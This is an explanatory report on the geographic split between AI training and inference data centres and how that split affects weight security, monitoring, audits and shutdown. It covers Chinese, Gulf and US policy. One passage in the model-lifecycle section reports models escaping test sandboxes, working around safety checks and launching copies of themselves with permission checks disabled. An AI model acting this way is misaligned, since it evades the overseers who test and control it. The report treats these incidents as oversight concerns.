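# Physical separation of AI training and inference sites, and what it means for oversight

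## Training, inference and four kinds of control

Companies that make large AI models use data centres for both training and inference. Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference is running the model with those numbers fixed to produce an answer, an image or a program. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in constant communication, but it needs no users nearby, so a company can do it wherever it finds land and electricity. Companies often run inference closer to their customers, at many sites in many countries, partly to reduce latency, the delay between a request and its response. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is based on the same contrast, that training runs depend far less on location than answering queries in real time does.

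A training site is a data centre, or a linked group of them, that a company uses mainly to train models, and an inference site is one that it uses mainly to run them for users. One building may well do both jobs, since the Brookings paper counts inference for research, alongside training, as part of developing a frontier model. How far the two kinds of site have moved apart is an empirical question. Anyone who wants to control a powerful model, whether the company that made it or a government, has to get hold of a file, a stream of messages, a machine or a running program. Moving the sites apart affects oversight because it changes who can get hold of these things.

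### What the weights are, and why they copy so easily

A large model is a neural network, which is to say layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of one such connection. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $f$ for the calculation the network performs. Inference takes a request $x$ and computes

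$$y = f(x;\theta),$$

leaving $\theta$ as it was. Training computes $f$ too, but then measures the error $L$ of the result and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this many thousands of times.

Much of the geography follows from these two lines. In the usual arrangement, all the chips in a training run work on a single $\theta$ and have to pool their corrections before the next step can start, so training servers need extremely fast links to one another, whereas designers of inference servers worry more about memory bandwidth and request scheduling, according to RTInsights' *Exploring the Sovereign AI Aspects of Inference Servers* (2026). Inference requests read $\theta$ without changing it and don't depend on one another, so a company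 can load one copy in Osaka and another in Frankfurt, and the two copies never have to communicate.

Copying a model takes far less time and hardware than training it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. A two-terabyte file crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second line in about 27 minutes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training, the longest part of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The copy works exactly as well as the original, so anyone with the copy and suitable chips can run the model.

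People can also carry the file by hand. In a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, Joshua Keating reports that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network.

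### One model from pre-training to release

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company (or, at Los Alamos, the laboratory) that runs the data centre or the cloud service in it. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, but often they are different organisations, and this can change several times in the life of one model.

The model that Anthropic released in September 2026 began with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a network enormous amounts of text so that it picks up general knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the data sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. This stage needs a large cluster of linked machines. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers own the machines they pre-train on and others rent from specialised compute providers. When a developer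 rents, a second company may control physical access to the machines even at this stage.

The next stage is post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the scores are used to adjust the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, so this stage can be spread across more than one kind of machine. Who operates the machines again depends on whether the developer owns or rents them.

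During training, Anthropic saved and tested "snapshots", copies of the weights at successive moments. It ran most of the tests in-house, on machines it owned or rented. Outside evaluators also tested several versions, including some that lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. An outside tester doesn't need to hold the weights, because the model can run on the developer's servers and send typed commands to the tester's computer. One risk of this arrangement is that the model can get out of the test environment. One partner saw the new model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) and read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which earlier Claude models went further and reached real computer systems, because someone had misconfigured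 a third party's test environment.

In the next stage, internal use, the developer's own staff work with a model, often before release. The model still runs on machines the developer owns or rents, but it now writes code and runs commands inside the company. Anthropic found the new model working around safety checks, or starting copies of itself with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored during this stage. Some models are only ever used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be stronger than the company's best public one at the time. The February risk report also mentions internal-only models that produce training data or score answers for reinforcement learning.

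Anthropic released the same set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

The number of operators also grows at release. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering its main commercial models through its own service and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Claude Gov, a separate family of models for national security customers, ran on the Secret and Top Secret clouds of Amazon Web Services (AWS), where every user needs a security clearance and must work from an accredited network.

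### What each control has to touch

Weight security means keeping copies of the weights away from anyone who should not have them. It has to cover every copy, on disk or loaded into chips, and everyone who can reach one. That group is large even before the model has customers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that building a model takes many teams and so leaves many people with access. Theft is serious because it is hard to undo. The developer has no control over a stolen copy, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief can strip out the safeguards and pass the model on.

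Monitoring of use means examining what people ask a model to do and what it does in reply, either live or from logs. The monitor can be on a different continent from the chips, as long as it receives the requests and responses or a record of them. If the developer receives neither, it cannot see how the model is used. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Gov that "we do not currently monitor usage".

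An audit is a check, by someone outside the team responsible, of what a company claims about its models or of what a site runs. An auditor can examine either the machines or their records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an audit of records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's February report with the help of a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review and some results of internal monitoring. An audit of records doesn't require anyone to enter a data centre, but the auditor has to trust that the records match the machines. Inspecting a machine also has gaps. For example, an inspector who verified only the weights file could not tell Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1.

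Shutdown means stopping a running process, either by ending a training run or by withdrawing a model from service. Operators usually do this through the control plane, the software they use to start, stop and configure machines at many sites. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives launching a new virtual server as a typical control-plane action. The running server belongs to what AWS calls the data plane, the part that does the work. Anyone without access to the control plane has to ask someone who has it, or cut the power. Stopping the process leaves the weights on the disk, so anyone who controls the machine can restart the process.

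### Three senses of "where"

"Where is the model?" has at least three answers, and arguments about oversight go wrong when people slide from one to another.

One kind of control comes from where the hardware is located. Location determines who can physically enter the building, which power line supplies it, and which physical threats it faces. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and American ownership did not protect them. The local state also has powers over the site, and may be able to compel the company to disclose data or change how it operates there.

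The location of the people who administer the machine also matters. An engineer with the right credentials can start or reconfigure a server from thousands of kilometres away, and can perhaps read what is on it. RTInsights treats where hardware sits, who owns and operates it, and who can administer it as separate questions. A government that requires the chips to be inside its borders settles only the first.

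The last is the company's legal home, the country whose courts and ministries can give it orders. Access to two earlier Claude models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page. Such an order goes to the company and takes effect wherever the company can carry it out. A developer can also have more than one legal home. In the European Economic Area, the provider of Anthropic's models is a separate company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited.

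The Los Alamos supercomputer is in New Mexico, at a laboratory that a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency. The model on the machine came from OpenAI, which runs neither the laboratory nor its network. This is an easy case because the laboratory, Triad and OpenAI all answer to the same national government. With a foreign host or a foreign cloud company, the hardware, its operator and the model's developer can fall under three different countries.

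### An invented example

A hypothetical developer trains its models at one remote campus, which it operates itself, and serves the finished model from 30 inference sites in several countries. It owns and operates 18 of these sites. A partner cloud company operates another 11, where it runs the model as part of its own service, using weights supplied by the developer. The last site is an air-gapped government installation, with no connection to outside networks, including the developer's.

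| Sites (all invented) | Number | Operator | Who administers the machines | Legal home of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 1 | Developer | Developer's engineers, on site and remotely | Developer's home country |
| Developer's inference sites | 18 | Developer | Developer's engineers, mostly remotely | Developer's home country |
| Partner's inference sites | 11 | Partner cloud | Partner's engineers, mostly remotely | Partner's home country |
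| Air-gapped installation | 1 | Government agency | Cleared staff on the premises | The government itself |

The table doesn't list the country where each machine is located, because sites in the same row can be in different countries. For example, one of the developer's 18 sites might be in a country where the developer has no engineers and its only legal presence is a small subsidiary.

At least 31 places hold the weights, counting the campus, and organizations other than the developer operate at least 12 of them. If the developer finds a dangerous fault and wants the model off everywhere by evening, its engineers can stop the 18 sites from their own control plane, but they need the partner to act at the next 11. For the last site, they must contact an agency that may have good reasons to keep the model running, and they cannot see whether it has stopped.

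## Why training and inference sites move apart, and how far they have

Companies usually give latency as the reason for putting inference close to users. Part of that latency comes from physics, and no engineer can remove it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The request has to reach the data centre and the response has to come back, so if the cable between them is $d$ kilometres long, the round trip takes at least

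$$t = \frac{2d}{200{,}000}\ \text{seconds}.$$

A site 1,000 km away therefore adds at least 10 milliseconds (ms), and a site 3,200 km away adds at least 32 ms. Real round trips take longer, because cables rarely run straight and each router adds a small delay. Opening a new encrypted connection typically takes two more round trips before the request can be sent, which would turn 32 ms into 96 ms. A lot of software avoids this by keeping its connections open.

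### Which uses need a nearby site

Whether 32 ms matters depends on how long everything else takes. The table shows the fibre delay as a share of the total time for six uses of a model, with an assumed round-number duration for each.

| Use | Assumed duration | Share due to 1,000 km | Share due to 3,200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction to a robot's movement | 50 ms | 20% | 64% |
| Code completion while a programmer types | 200 ms | 5% | 16% |
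| Spoken exchange | 300 ms | 3% | 11% |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 20 seconds | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Agent task with 200 exchanges with the user's computer | 1 hour | 0.06% | 0.18% |
| Overnight batch job | 8 hours | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The robot is the clearest case for a nearby site. A 32 ms delay takes up so much of its 50 ms that an engineer would probably put a small model on the robot itself. A voice service can tolerate 32 ms, but speech recognition, the model's computation and speech synthesis all have to fit into the same 300 ms, so its engineers would still prefer a shorter delay. Nobody would notice the delay in the 20-second answer. Models usually send text as they produce it, so distance delays the start of the stream by 32 ms but doesn't slow it after that.

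Agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, are harder to site because the delay from distance depends on how often they wait for the user's computer. An agent that works inside the data centre and reports back at the end is barely slowed by distance. If it waits for the user's computer 200 times in an hour, transmission through the fibre adds 6.4 seconds. If it makes 20,000 exchanges in that hour to control someone's desktop step by step, transmission takes 640 seconds, nearly 18% of the hour.

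Loizeau (2025), in *The rise of AI is reshaping data-centre infrastructure and site deployment strategy*, a note for the consultancy Analysys Mason, gives the usual account of siting, with training in remote data centres and inference near users. Uptime Intelligence's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) supports the first part, calling the latency of external networks "irrelevant" to training. The account is right about training but too broad about inference, since only the workloads in the top three rows of the table, and occasionally an agent that takes many quick steps, give anyone a strong reason to build near users. Latency alone wouldn't prevent a company from serving everything else from another continent.

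### Power, neighbours, law and idle machines

The latency that matters in training is between the chips. Loizeau estimates that if Meta had spread the training of its Llama 3.1 405B model over several campuses, network limits would have added 1–5% to the training time. This penalty is modest, but a company will avoid it if it can find enough electricity in one place. By Loizeau's figures, the 16,000 chips that Meta used need about 27 megawatts (MW), as much as 23,000 American households. Developers and governments now plan campuses that need gigawatts (GW), and at that scale the availability of power tends to determine the location before anyone considers users. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argue in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the Gulf states became attractive just as American grids were reaching their physical limits. They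 argue that Europe could have taken some of the load, but had power shortages and slow permitting.

Long waits for a grid connection push builders away from cities, as do neighbours who object to the noise or fear higher bills. These pressures affect inference as well as training. Inference chips also draw power all day, and a company that can't get a connection near its customers has good reason to use a more distant site for requests that can tolerate delay.

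Some countries have data-residency rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. These rules apply mainly to the data that users send in, so they can lead companies to run inference in a user's country even when latency would allow it to run elsewhere. A hospital chain's overnight batch job, for instance, could tolerate the delay of running abroad but may still have to run in the hospital chain's own country.

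Using training clusters for inference between training runs works against separation. Uptime Intelligence describes training hardware as either fully busy or completely idle, and inference is the only other work it can do. The chips are expensive, so a developer with an idle training campus is likely to serve customers from it, however remote it is, and can do so without building or moving anything.

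### China's plan to send computing west

China's national policy "Eastern Data, Western Computing" divides computing work by how quickly people need the result. Most users and companies are in the east, while the west has land, cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. The government officially launched the policy in February 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. In *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, Hanso (2025) places it in a line of state projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

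*全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, an implementation plan of May 2021, sets out the division of labour. It gives four remote hubs (Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia) "non-real-time" work, such as back-office processing, offline analysis and backups. The other four hubs are close to users, in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou-Shenzhen and Chengdu-Chongqing. The plan, which came out a year and a half before ChatGPT, lists AI inference among the real-time uses, alongside telemedicine and video calls, but does not mention AI training. Later commentators added training to the work that the plan sends west.

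At least one operator had already arranged its sites in a similar way. *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), a company article from Tianyi Cloud, China Telecom's cloud arm, describes a layout the company settled on in 2020. Sites in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou hold backups and do offline analysis for the whole country, while those in the four populous regions handle video and online shopping. But the layout places Gansu and Ningxia in its local layer, for low-latency uses such as connected vehicles, which is nearly the opposite of what state planners intended for them.

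#### The 20 ms target

The policy's 2021 plan sets a latency target of 20 ms one way, from end to end, for clusters that support real-time work, and 10 ms for data centres inside cities. Light travels 200 km per ms in fibre, so 20 ms allows 4,000 km of cable. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, is about 1,700 km from Beijing in a straight line, or about 9 ms, so distance alone doesn't prevent it from meeting the 20 ms target.

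Many western centres still miss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which relays reporting by Reuters and attributes the problem to infrastructure. In an example from Hanso, data leaving Qingyang, in Gansu, first goes west to Lanzhou, then back southeast to Xi'an, and only then towards the coast. Other accounts are more positive. For example, a Chinese financial site's review of the first three years, which Hanso cites, said demand was moving west in an orderly way, although the network was still underdeveloped.

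Some of the disagreement may come from whether delay is measured one way or as a round trip. A centre with a delay of 15 ms each way meets the plan's target, but anyone who measures the round trip will get 30 ms and record a failure. A western centre that handles only backups and offline analysis, as the planners intended, has little need to meet the target.

Low use is better documented than high latency. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, all in remote hubs, had filled only 34–41% of their racks. The government wanted a national average of at least 60% by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that many centres ran at 20–30% of capacity and more than 100 projects were cancelled over 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Customers often used the western halls for storage, so Chinese analysts started calling the policy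 "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

The price of long-distance lines is one reason the sites move apart. Hanso puts the rent for a private line of one gigabit per second at about 160,000 yuan a month, which is 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks. This expense mostly affects work that moves a lot of data. A text answer might be 4 kilobytes, and one such line could carry about 31,000 of them every second. On network costs alone, a chatbot suits a remote site better than video processing does, although the 2021 plan would place video processing, rather than chatbots, at remote sites.

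#### Did the computing go west?

Irene and Nick, in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, doubt that the policy changed very much where the chips are. Only four of the eight hubs are remote to begin with. In 2025 data on chip locations from a research institute under the industry ministry, the leading provinces were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia came fourth and fifth, and Gansu and Ningxia weren't in the top ten.

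They instead describe the pattern as "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute". Beijing's data centres extend into Hebei, and Shanghai's into the cheaper parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's deployment of its model on the Wuhu cluster, which Hanso counts among the national programme's successes, fits this pattern well. Wuhu is in Anhui and belongs to Shanghai's hub, the Yangtze River Delta.

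Local figures for capacity suggest otherwise. According to a table that Hanso compiled, by the end of 2024 Guizhou had 55 exaflops of computing power (an exaflops is $10^{18}$ calculations per second), Inner Mongolia had 50.6, and Qingyang, in Gansu, had 50. Their total of 156 exaflops is more than half of the 268 that the government reported for the whole country in September 2024. Gansu alone would have nearly a fifth of the national total, which is hard to reconcile with its place outside the top ten provinces for chips. The most likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. A chip does more calculations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The national total is for 32-bit numbers, the table's figure for Ningxia is for 16-bit ones, and most of its other entries don't list a precision. The chip ranking is probably the safer guide, though it doesn't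 show how far ahead Hebei is.

The economic case for the policy also looks weaker than the planners suggested. They justified it by pointing out that electricity can be 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW site over three years, because chips and construction cost so much. The two figures can both be true, since operating costs exclude the chips.

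Moving a site west would roughly halve its electricity bill. Site Selection's *How to Pick Your Hub* gives industrial power prices of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the eastern hubs and 0.28 to 0.40 in the western ones. A 400 MW site at full load uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours in three years, which at the middle of each range comes to 7.4 billion yuan in the east and 3.6 billion in the west. The saving of 3.8 billion yuan, about $560 million, is about 2.6% of the site's total cost if Zakaria is right. A site that left 3% of its chips idle because it lacked customers or technicians would lose as much as it had saved, and several western clusters have left a far larger share idle.

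The supply of technicians limits where data centres can be built. In a 2021 industry survey that Irene and Nick cite, 87.5% of China's data-centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country. The argument may not apply to the United States. Irene and Nick also note that China's land system makes it easier to build where it's convenient. If a developer can't get a large grid connection near a city at any price, the price of electricity does little to predict where it will build.

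The Chinese government's 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, still supports moving non-real-time computing to the western hubs. It also set a target for the hub regions to take more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. But the hub regions include Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so builders could have met that target without putting any new chips in the west.

Some inference may now be moving there too. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports computing companies that help to build a base for Chongqing in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, with clusters on the scale of ten thousand chips. Officials call it a low-cost "token factory". Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a token factory is an inference site. Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, is about 2,300 km from Chongqing in a straight line, so a network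 round trip takes at least 23 ms. The 2021 plan's categories would not put inference in such a place, but the table above suggests that the site would work well for long answers and batch jobs.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

A government has used latency to justify a very large site in the Gulf. On 15 May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said the campus would provide "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km.

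A round trip over fibre to a user 3,200 km away takes at least 32 ms, which should be compared with the delay from the alternative site. Frankfurt, a plausible place to serve the Gulf from, is about 4,800 km from Abu Dhabi in a straight line, so a user in Abu Dhabi would wait at least 48 ms for a round trip to Frankfurt and almost nothing for one to a local site. Those 48 ms would be 16% of a 300 ms spoken exchange and 0.24% of a 20-second answer. The delay is therefore a reason to run voice services from a local site, but they seem unlikely to need 5 GW.

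Electricity supply and politics explain more about why the campus is in the UAE. Patel and colleagues expected it to do both training and inference, and saw it as a way for American companies to get electricity they lacked at home. At full size, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for the chips.

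Under the announced terms, G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the computing power. The two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities, and the UAE would take measures to prevent diversion of the technology. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would run the data centres and manage the cloud services. The US Department of Commerce announcement doesn't specify how anyone would verify any of this or secure the model weights.

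It doesn't give a number of chips either. Patel and colleagues reported an import quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the commerce department's export control agency, went further and gave G42 licence-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

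Construction has been slower. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster expected to cost $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by December 2026, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW. The site was only then entering commissioning, the testing done before a data centre opens, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. So the finished buildings cover 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and they are not yet in use. At the 1.7 kilowatts per chip that Loizeau gives for Nvidia's H100, including cooling and other overheads, 200 MW would support about 118,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of one year's reported quota, and the number would be lower for newer chips that draw more power.

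Officials began to revise the plan for the campus after Iranian attacks on data centres in the region, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Four people familiar with the discussions expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single 10-square-mile site. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

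Splitting the site would make little difference to users, since a few hundred kilometres within the UAE add only a few milliseconds of delay. It would affect training more, because training would have to run over links between the sites or fit into one of them. The known plans for the first phase are mostly about inference anyway. Larry Ellison, chairman of project partner Oracle, said it would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

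### An American rule on where chips and weights could go

In January 2025, four months before the Abu Dhabi announcement, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made such a campus very difficult to build. The rule was meant to let American companies and their allies build abroad "while keeping frontier training at home", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is the closest any government has come to writing the separation of training and inference into law worldwide.

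The rule sorted countries into tiers. Companies could put as much computing power as they liked in the top tier, made up of the United States and close allies. To build elsewhere without asking permission each time, a company from the top tier could apply for a trusted status that limited where it could put its chips. American companies with this status had to keep at least half of their total computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country there (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

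For a hypothetical company with a million identical chips, this means at least 500,000 in the United States and at most 250,000 in countries outside the top tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries. To place all 250,000, the company would have had to spread them over at least four countries. The UAE was outside the top tier, so American companies would have needed about 5.7 million chips between them worldwide to put 400,000 there, their reported share of the Abu Dhabi quota for a single year.

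These limits applied to the quantity of chips and didn't mention their use. Other parts of the rule did distinguish training from inference. One exception in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let companies in allied countries receive chips without a licence. A company that used the exception had to certify that, unless authorised, it would not rent those chips to firms from outside the allied group for training the most powerful models. The certificate included no such promise about inference.

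The rule also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time. Sending controlled weights abroad would require a licence, except for companies headquartered in allied countries, which could store weights in most of the world if the building met certain security guidelines. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules, as well as fine-tuned or compressed versions of controlled weights. If the rule had taken hold, it would have given the American government a say over many inference sites, wherever they were.

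Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the US government was imposing a global shortage of computing power through the rule's 25% and 7% limits, and that the criteria for trusted status were unclear.

No company ever had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The Abu Dhabi announcement came two days later. In May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the commerce department had not taken the steps needed to remove it. The department removed most of it, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues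 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The replacement focuses more on who uses the chips than on where American companies put them. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop people getting around export restrictions by renting chips remotely in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s, and Morrison Foerster notes that it applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer over several buildings. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to qualifying American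 companies if the supplier reports them. An American developer that wants to train a model in the Gulf or serve one from São Paulo now faces fewer obstacles from its own government than it would have under the 2025 rule.

### How much separation there is

Training and inference sites are less separated than the standard account implies. Training can run far from users, and the biggest new sites are built where power is available. But China's attempt to sort computing by distance, the best documented so far, left many data halls in the west half empty and put many of the chips within easy reach of the big eastern cities. The Abu Dhabi campus, which its sponsors promoted for inference, is also meant for training. The separation is probably between sites near users and sites near power, with training mostly near power and inference in both.

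The size of this imbalance depends on how much of the world's AI computing is inference, and estimates of that share are hard to compare. In May 2025 Loizeau expected inference to overtake training in installed capacity "in the next few years". Installed capacity counts the machines that companies set aside for each job, not the work those machines do. The two can differ greatly because reinforcement learning involves so much inference.

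Suppose a developer uses 35% of its computing for pre-training and experiments, 25% for rollouts (the attempts at tasks that a model makes during reinforcement learning), 10% for its own staff's use of its models, and 30% for customers. Inference is 30% of the total if it includes only customer use, 40% if it also includes staff use, and 65% if it includes every calculation with fixed weights, rollouts among them. A dispute over whether inference is a third or two-thirds of computing may therefore be about whether to count rollouts.

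Only the 30% of the developer's computing that serves waiting users might need to be near them. If a third of that is voice, code completion and other uses where a few dozen milliseconds matter, latency gives the developer a reason to keep 10% of its computing near its customers. It can put the other 90% wherever it finds power and the law allows.

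## Work that crosses the line between training and inference sites

Companies don't divide training and inference neatly between sites. Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training, and companies use the same machines for both, spread single training runs over several sites, and use new models internally before releasing them to customers. This makes it harder for a government to write one set of rules for training sites and another for the rest.

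### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. One group of chips, the trainer, keeps the master copy of the weights and sends a copy to a group of inference machines. These machines take a batch of $B$ tasks and attempt each one $G$ times, which gives $B \times G$ rollouts. Once the rollouts are scored, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the inference machines receive the new version and start on the next batch.

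The machines attempt each task several times because the trainer learns from differences between the attempts. In one common method, GRPO, a rollout with score $r$ counts towards the update in proportion to

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. If one attempt in four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all four succeed, they all count for zero, and the inference machines have produced four rollouts that teach the model nothing.

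Generating rollouts usually takes longer than everything else in the loop. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In their own smaller test it took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was at least twice that. Answer length probably explains much of this variation.

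The share of time spent on rollouts isn't always their share of computing. If the same chips generate the rollouts and then do the update, 85% of the time is also 85% of the chip-hours, though many of the chips may be idle while the longest answers finish. If separate machines do the two jobs at once, the share of computing depends on how many machines do each job. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts take up to 70% of computing resources with answers of 16,000 tokens. All these figures leave out pre-training, which has no rollouts. A developer that used a third of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and 80% of that for rollouts, would be using about 27% of its training compute for inference.

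Rollouts can run far from the trainer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a coding tool, further trained Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model with about a trillion weights. The training used GPUs (the chips that do the heavy computing) in three regions and ordinary processors in four. A second company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The ordinary processors hosted the sealed-off virtual computers in which the model edited and ran code, on the same platform as Cursor's cloud agents for customers.

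After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new version of the model, so no cluster needed a direct connection to the trainer. During the run, another company's machines on two continents held complete and nearly current copies of an unreleased model. Shutting down one of those clusters would probably not have stopped the training. Cursor reports many cases in which the training job continued despite partial or complete failures of the inference or coding services.

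### How long the weights take to send

A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bytes each takes

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{R}\ \text{seconds}$$

to cross a line that carries $R$ bits per second. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes (TB). The table gives the time for a full copy and for an update containing only 2% as much data.

| Line speed | Full copy, 2 TB | Update, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 5.3 minutes |
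| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 100 Gb/s | 160 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 10 Tb/s | 1.6 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

A wait of 160 seconds is tolerable in reinforcement learning because each pass through the loop is slow anyway. *SortedRL* reports that the rollouts for one step take 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The inference machines can also keep working with slightly old weights while the new ones arrive. The trainer then learns from attempts by an earlier version of the model, so the training method has to tolerate or correct for the difference.

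Slow connections can still be a problem. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a geographically distributed run in which a 62 GB model took an average of 14 minutes to reach the inference machines, or about 0.6 Gb/s. Sending only the changed weights removes most of this delay, because each step of reinforcement learning changes most weights too little to alter their values after rounding to 16 bits.

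Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* reports that over 98% of the weights were identical from one version to the next. In its sample set-up, a full copy of the weights was 1,024 gibibytes and the average update was 20.3 gibibytes. Total traffic over 50 steps fell by about 94%, rather than the 98% those sizes imply, because the trainer still sent an occasional full copy. Fireworks AI sells this service, but its figure is believable because *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a similar system for machines in several regions and clouds, reports that only about 1% of the weights change at each step.

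Pre-training across sites is harder. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains the simplest method, in which each site calculates corrections to the model's weights from its own part of a batch of data, and the sites pool these corrections at every step. A set of corrections contains one number per weight, so for a trillion-weight model it is again about 2 TB.

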